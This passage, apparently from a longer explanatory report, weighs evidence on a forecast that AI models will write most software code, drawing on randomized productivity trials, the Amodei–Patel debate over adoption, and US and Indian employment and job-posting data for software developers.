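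Woodruff also says people wrote and reviewed all the failed systems "the old way", a stronger claim than Microsoft made about its own outage. For now, these failures are not evidence for or against AI-written code.

Microsoft traced the failure to a bug in a fix it had released in July to the servers that handle Microsoft 365 traffic. The bug did no harm for more than three months, until a particular kind of load made the servers lock up. A similar bug in code that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote in November might not surface until after Amodei's window closes.

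### What controlled trials have found

In a randomized trial, researchers assign access to AI at random, by person or by task, to compare work with and without it. The best-known early result is that developers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished about 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, traces this to a single exercise in which 95 developers built a small web server in JavaScript. GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran the study.

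A later experiment at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company covered 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. The average gain was 26%, about half of GitHub's figure. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that most of the gain came from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all.

METR tested how AI tools from the first half of 2025 affected experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. This result is still widely quoted, but the tools tested are more than a year old.

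METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. As before, developers described each task in advance, and whether they could use AI for it was decided at random.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
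| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) doesn't trust the new estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part when they learned they would have to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

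One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose this developer had one such task and eight others that each took two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. AI would cut the total time from 36 hours to 17.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer submitted only the eight ordinary tasks, the experiment would measure a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate how much AI helped. It found other problems too. Some developers gave up on tasks when they couldn't use AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. The finished work also differed in quality, for example in how many tests it included.

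A refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI saves a lot of time. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, but people may take one because it is comfortable, even if traffic makes it slow. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong about their own speed, which is a good reason for caution. The same caution applies to a METR chart that vibecodehq.pages.dev reproduces, in which technical workers estimated in early 2026 that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.6 to 2.1.

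The second trial allows a rough comparison with the Davos forecast. If models did more than half of the work, measured in hours, and people rarely had to correct them, the time a person spends on each task should fall by more than half. At the most favorable end of METR's intervals, it fell by only 38%. The missing tasks could account for the difference, but the result suggests that the models of late 2025 were not doing most of the ordinary work on these projects.

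Trials since then have measured more than speed. *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026) found that coding agents improve productivity but harm developers' understanding. If this is generally true, a company that has agents write its code also makes its engineers worse at the reviewing and debugging it still needs from them. It would then lose part of the productivity gain when the code breaks.

This evidence is hard to combine because researchers measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature in November and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses about five of them, so two studies of productivity can have no measures in common. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple answer that holds everywhere.

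### Slow companies or incapable models

Amodei and Patel argued in February about why most companies weren't getting more out of AI. Amodei thinks adoption is faster than for any earlier technology but still takes time. When Anthropic sells Claude Code to a large company, he said, its leaders have to decide that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, explain the product to the managers below them and plan how to give it to 3,000 developers. Somebody has to change security permissions. An old program that checks code before release may need rewriting, which the model can do, but only if a person tells it to.

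Amodei cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that adoption is fast. The company's revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

Patel called this explanation "cope". Companies hire people all the time, even though new employees learn the job slowly and may turn out to be bad hires. An AI model can read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. An employer that finds a good model can use more copies of it. Patel argued that if AI could really do the job, companies would find it easier to take on than a person, so their slow adoption suggests that it can't. He accepted that adoption might cause a slight delay.

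The comparison with hiring leaves out an advantage people have over agents, which is that companies already know how to give a new employee a contract, a manager and limited access to their systems, and whom to hold responsible if she breaks something. Debian's rule, for example, allows an agent to write a change but requires a person to take responsibility for it, however well the agent programs.

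Regional differences also support Amodei. In JetBrains' survey, 32–35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea let agents write more than 80% of their code, about twice the share in Europe and the UK. European developers can use the strongest models too, so the models' abilities can't easily explain the gap. Daily use of agents also rose from 14% to 37% within about a year, which suggests the technology is still spreading.

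Amazon and Uber are better evidence for Patel. Amazon encouraged its staff to use AI, and Uber had clearly approved large spending on it, so neither company was waiting for legal or budget approval. Amazon's push led to wasted activity, and Uber's chief operating officer saw no measurable gain. Amodei could reply that these companies bought the tools without reorganizing the work around them. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if he could say in advance how long reorganizing should take.

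Patel also doubts that models can learn on the job. When he had AI pick clips from interviews, he rated the results about seven out of ten, and he couldn't teach the model to improve as he could a human editor. Amodei answered that this isn't what keeps coding agents from working end to end, and that unfamiliarity with the codebase isn't among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel thought programming might be a special case, because the codebase contains so much of what a worker needs to know. Amodei replied that a model reading the codebase is learning what a new employee might take six months to learn. But much of what an engineer needs to know apparently isn't in anything a model can read. When Stack Overflow asked developers where they look for specific answers about their work, 72% named their colleagues, 63% the code and 60% the documentation.

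Some observations fit both views. C and C++ developers still write 38% of their code by hand, while agents write more than half of the code for developers who mainly use JavaScript or Go. Models may be worse at C++, but companies also use it in cars and medical devices, where a mistake can kill someone, so approval is slow. Similarly, developers may keep agents away from running systems because the agents make mistakes there or because company rules forbid it.

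Anthropic is the most useful comparison, since it has the best access to its own models and strong reasons to use them. Developers elsewhere let agents write a little under half of their code, while Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. Amodei's explanation probably accounts for much of that gap. But it can't explain why people at Anthropic still do work such as choosing goals and catching Claude's mistakes, because procurement doesn't delay the use of Claude there. Patel's explanation fits that remaining work better, and models would have to take over that work for the Davos forecast to come true.

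## Demand for software engineers

By October 2026, US employers were advertising about a quarter more jobs for software developers than in the spring of 2025, although the youngest developers were finding it much harder to get hired. The Davos forecast was about the work models would do, and Amodei treats the number of engineers companies want as a separate question. Most people probably think of employment when they hear the forecast, because engineers care more about their jobs than about their share of the tasks.

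### What Amodei and Cherny expect

Amodei complained to Patel in February that people had taken his forecast that AI would write 90% of code to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He called the two claims "worlds apart". He does expect demand for engineers to fall by 90% after they have moved on to higher-level work, but he gave no date.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that employers face a choice between using AI for "cost savings", doing the same work with fewer people, and "innovation", doing more with the same number. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the market will eventually produce both. By May he was putting more weight on innovation. Fortune (2026) reported that he had invoked the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that using something more efficiently may increase its total use. He also cited Amdahl's law, which implies that people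 remain necessary as long as there is some part of the job AI can't do. He cautioned that AI is moving faster than past technologies, so new work may come too late for people who lose their jobs.

In February, Boris Cherny of Claude Code predicted that by the end of 2026 "everyone is going to be a product manager, and everyone codes", and that "builder" would start to replace "software engineer" as a job title. Munis reports that everyone on Cherny's team already codes, including the finance person. Cherny compared engineers to scribes, who, once printing arrived, spent less time copying books and more time binding and illustrating them.

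The comparison to printing isn't very comforting, since printing eventually left scribes with little work, and Cherny did say that the change would be painful for many. If someone in finance can build the report she needs, her company has one more person making software and may have less need for the engineer who used to build such reports. Tracking both changes would require separate counts of software engineers and of everyone who codes.

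### How cheaper software affects jobs

Suppose 100 engineers deliver 100 projects a year, and then AI lets each engineer deliver two and the price of a project falls by half. The number of engineers employers need depends on how many projects buyers want at the new price.

| Projects buyers want at half the price | Engineers needed |
|---|---|
| 120 | 60 |
| 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 150 |

The online shop, for example, may have put off building a page where customers can track their refunds because it cost too much. At half the price, it might order the page and perhaps two other features. Or it might already have all the software it wants and keep the savings.

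Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If engineers become k times as productive and the price of a project falls to 1/k of what it was, buyers want k^ε times as many projects, and the number of engineers is multiplied by k^(ε − 1). Employment therefore grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

This assumes the whole price goes to engineers' pay. If their pay makes up only half of it, doubling their productivity cuts the price by a quarter. Buyers would still have to double their orders to keep all 100 engineers busy, which would take an elasticity of about 2.4.

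Demand for software also has to grow faster as models take over more of the work. If models do 90% of each project and the rest takes people as long as before, one engineer can deliver ten projects in the time one used to take. Buyers would have to want 1,000 projects to keep 100 engineers employed. If they still wanted only 100, employers would need ten engineers, which is Amodei's 90% fall in demand for engineers. If models did everything, no increase in orders would save the old jobs, and engineers would have to find new kinds of work.

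In February, Patel saw no sign of the surge in new software that you would expect if demand were very elastic. The job market since then somewhat supports the more optimistic view.

### The latest figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts software developers most directly, by surveying employers. officeblues.pages.dev reproduces its results for May 2025, and bls-wages.pages.dev's *Software Developers salary* reproduces those for May 2024. Both surveys predate the Davos forecast. More recent evidence covers broader groups of workers or counts job advertisements. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) includes both kinds. CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade report, gives figures from CompTIA, a US technology industry group.

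| US measure | Latest figure | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers employed | 1,687,890 in May 2025 | Up 2.0% in a year | officeblues.pages.dev |
| Developers' median pay | $135,980 in May 2025 | Up 2.2% in a year, before inflation | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Jobs in computer systems design | 2.36 million in September 2026 | Down 5% from March 2023 | Pallás |
| Unemployment in tech occupations | 2.8% in July 2026 | 4.3% for all workers | CBINEWS |
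| Software job postings on Indeed | Data to 9 October 2026 | Up 28% since May 2025 | Pallás |
| Developers aged 22–25 employed | Stanford's AI Index, April 2026 | Down nearly 20% since 2024 | Pallás |

The computer systems design industry consists of firms that build and run software for other companies. The count includes their accountants but excludes developers who work for banks or shops. This matters because jobs may be moving between industries. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reports that the information sector, which includes software publishers, lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November 2026, but that many of these workers now do similar work at places that BLS classifies differently. CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), published on 4 December, is consistent with this and reports that hiring activity is well ahead of last year's.

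The low unemployment rate in tech occupations can hide weak demand for workers. According to CompTIA, these occupations employed about 26,000 fewer people in July than in June, while their unemployment rate fell from 2.9% to 2.8%. If fewer people had tech jobs and fewer were looking for them, some must have left the field, although CBINEWS interprets the figures as a sign that displaced workers were quickly finding new jobs. BLS also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't appear in the rate for any occupation.

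US software job postings have partly recovered from a very low point. Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, found in July 2026 that they had risen almost 15% since the launch of Claude Code in February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior positions accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups.

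Job postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because a company can hire ten engineers through one advertisement or publish an advertisement without intending to hire anybody. Pallás cites an estimate by the recruiting software company Greenhouse that 18–22% of postings on its platform were such "ghost jobs". AI may be increasing the number of ghost jobs by making advertisements easier to write.

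Young developers are doing worst, while employment of older developers has continued to grow. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) compared the 15% rise in listings with the 20% fall in young developers' employment. The two figures cover different periods, but they are consistent if companies want people who can direct agents and judge their work.

BLS projects that the number of software developers, quality analysts and testers will keep growing, by 10% between 2025 and 2035. For developers alone, WageDex puts the projection at 17,470 new jobs a year, plus far more openings to replace people who leave. If Amodei is right that demand will eventually fall by 90%, and this happens within that decade, the BLS projection will be badly wrong.

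The trend is different in India, which does a large share of the world's outsourced technology work. IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports that technology hiring had weakened, even though total postings on Indeed were 8.3% higher in July 2026 than a year before. Postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support fell 24%, apparently over three months. These aren't mainly programming jobs, but they include routine technical work of the kind that companies often outsource and that agents may be able to take over.

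### Other reasons for the slump and the recovery

Much of the fall in US software hiring happened too early for AI to have caused it. According to Pallás, postings peaked on 28 February 2022 and had dropped 39% by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which was more than half of the total decline.

Interest rates are one likely cause of the fall in job postings. The Federal Reserve began raising rates two weeks after the peak, and took them from 0.08% to 5.33% in about a year and a half. A company pays for software now and earns the money back over several years, so higher rates make projects less attractive. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. At the peak there were 2.3 times as many software postings as before the pandemic, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) found that no other field had such a large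 boom and bust.

A tax change made developers more expensive at about the same time. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. A company that took in $1 million and paid all of it to developers made no profit, but it could deduct at most a fifth of those salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000. Congress reversed the change in July 2025. Pallás found no serious study of how the change affected hiring.

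These causes make it as hard to credit AI with the recovery as to blame it for the fall. Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing of the rebound and the arrival of coding agents "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", but warns that correlation isn't causation. The tax change also ended that year, and interest rates had come down from their peak.

Offshoring could reduce employment in the US without reducing the world's demand for engineers. If American companies were moving a lot of technical work to India, technology postings there should be rising. Based on the July figures, they appear to be falling, at least for infrastructure and support, though companies could still be moving work to other countries.

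Companies' explanations of layoffs are weak evidence. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. AI companies also benefit from that explanation because it makes their products look powerful. A better test is whether models were already doing the work when the employees left, or whether the remaining staff had to take it over or leave it undone. In late 2025, Indeed's Laura Ullrich attributed the slowdown in tech hiring partly to earlier overstaffing and partly to AI, according to CIO Dive. In most layoffs, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

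### Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI

To separate AI's effect from these other causes, researchers can compare jobs that AI can affect a lot with jobs that it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this in three steps:

1. They took records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.
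2. They matched job titles to occupations and divided the occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible their tasks were to AI.
3. For each age group, they compared employment growth since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups with growth in the other three.

Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, the more exposed group was 19% smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the less exposed group. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, though a general slump in exposed occupations should have hurt them too.

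The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers were not leaving or losing exposed jobs more often than before. Base pay changed little, although for a time pay grew somewhat faster for young software developers than for older ones, perhaps because firms had cut back on hiring lower-paid young developers.

The researchers tested several other explanations. Allowing for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference, which also counts against the tax rule as the main cause. But this means the study is about exposed jobs in general, and the pattern doesn't depend on software engineers.

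Education is a more serious problem. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts that to nine points, which is only weakly significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since models are good at the formal knowledge people learn in college. Alternatively, the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work.

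Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the fall reversed a pandemic boom, but calculate that of the 30 points exposed jobs have lost since mid-2020, about 17 took them below their earlier position. Using online profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. The ADP data don't show this, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

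ADP's customers may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the ADP sample but only two in a national census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

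In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) used a national household survey to study programmers' employment, adjusting for how the industries that employ them were doing. They found that employment growth had slowed from around the launch of ChatGPT because of something specific to programming occupations. The Decoder reports that the growth rate had nearly halved, though employment was still rising. The timing makes automation a less likely explanation, because the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 could do only a small part of a programmer's job. Employers may have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or the cause may have been something else.

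### What jobs can reveal about the forecast

Employment data are most useful as evidence against the strict version of the Davos forecast. If models did practically all the work engineers across the industry were doing in January 2026, employers would have little reason to advertise for more senior developers, unless those developers had moved on to entirely new tasks. But the 2026 surveys show that many developers were still writing code by hand and running systems themselves.

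The number of jobs is almost no help in judging whether models do "most" of engineers' work. If models did 60% of every project, each engineer could deliver 2.5 times as many projects. Employers would need more engineers if buyers wanted more than 2.5 times as much software, and fewer if they wanted less than that. A fall in employment wouldn't confirm the forecast, because high interest rates could cause it even if models did very little. The middle test also requires the forecast to hold at only one leading AI company, whose engineers are too few to show up in national statistics.

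Employment figures directly test Amodei's expectation that demand for software engineers will fall by 90%. A fall that large would leave the US with about 169,000 software developers. The 2026 data show no sign of it, but he set no deadline, so his forecast hasn't been proven wrong.

The data also arrive late. The payroll study ends in June 2026, before the forecast window opened, and as of December the latest BLS count of developers is for May 2025. The count for May 2027, the first after the window closes, will probably not come out until 2028.
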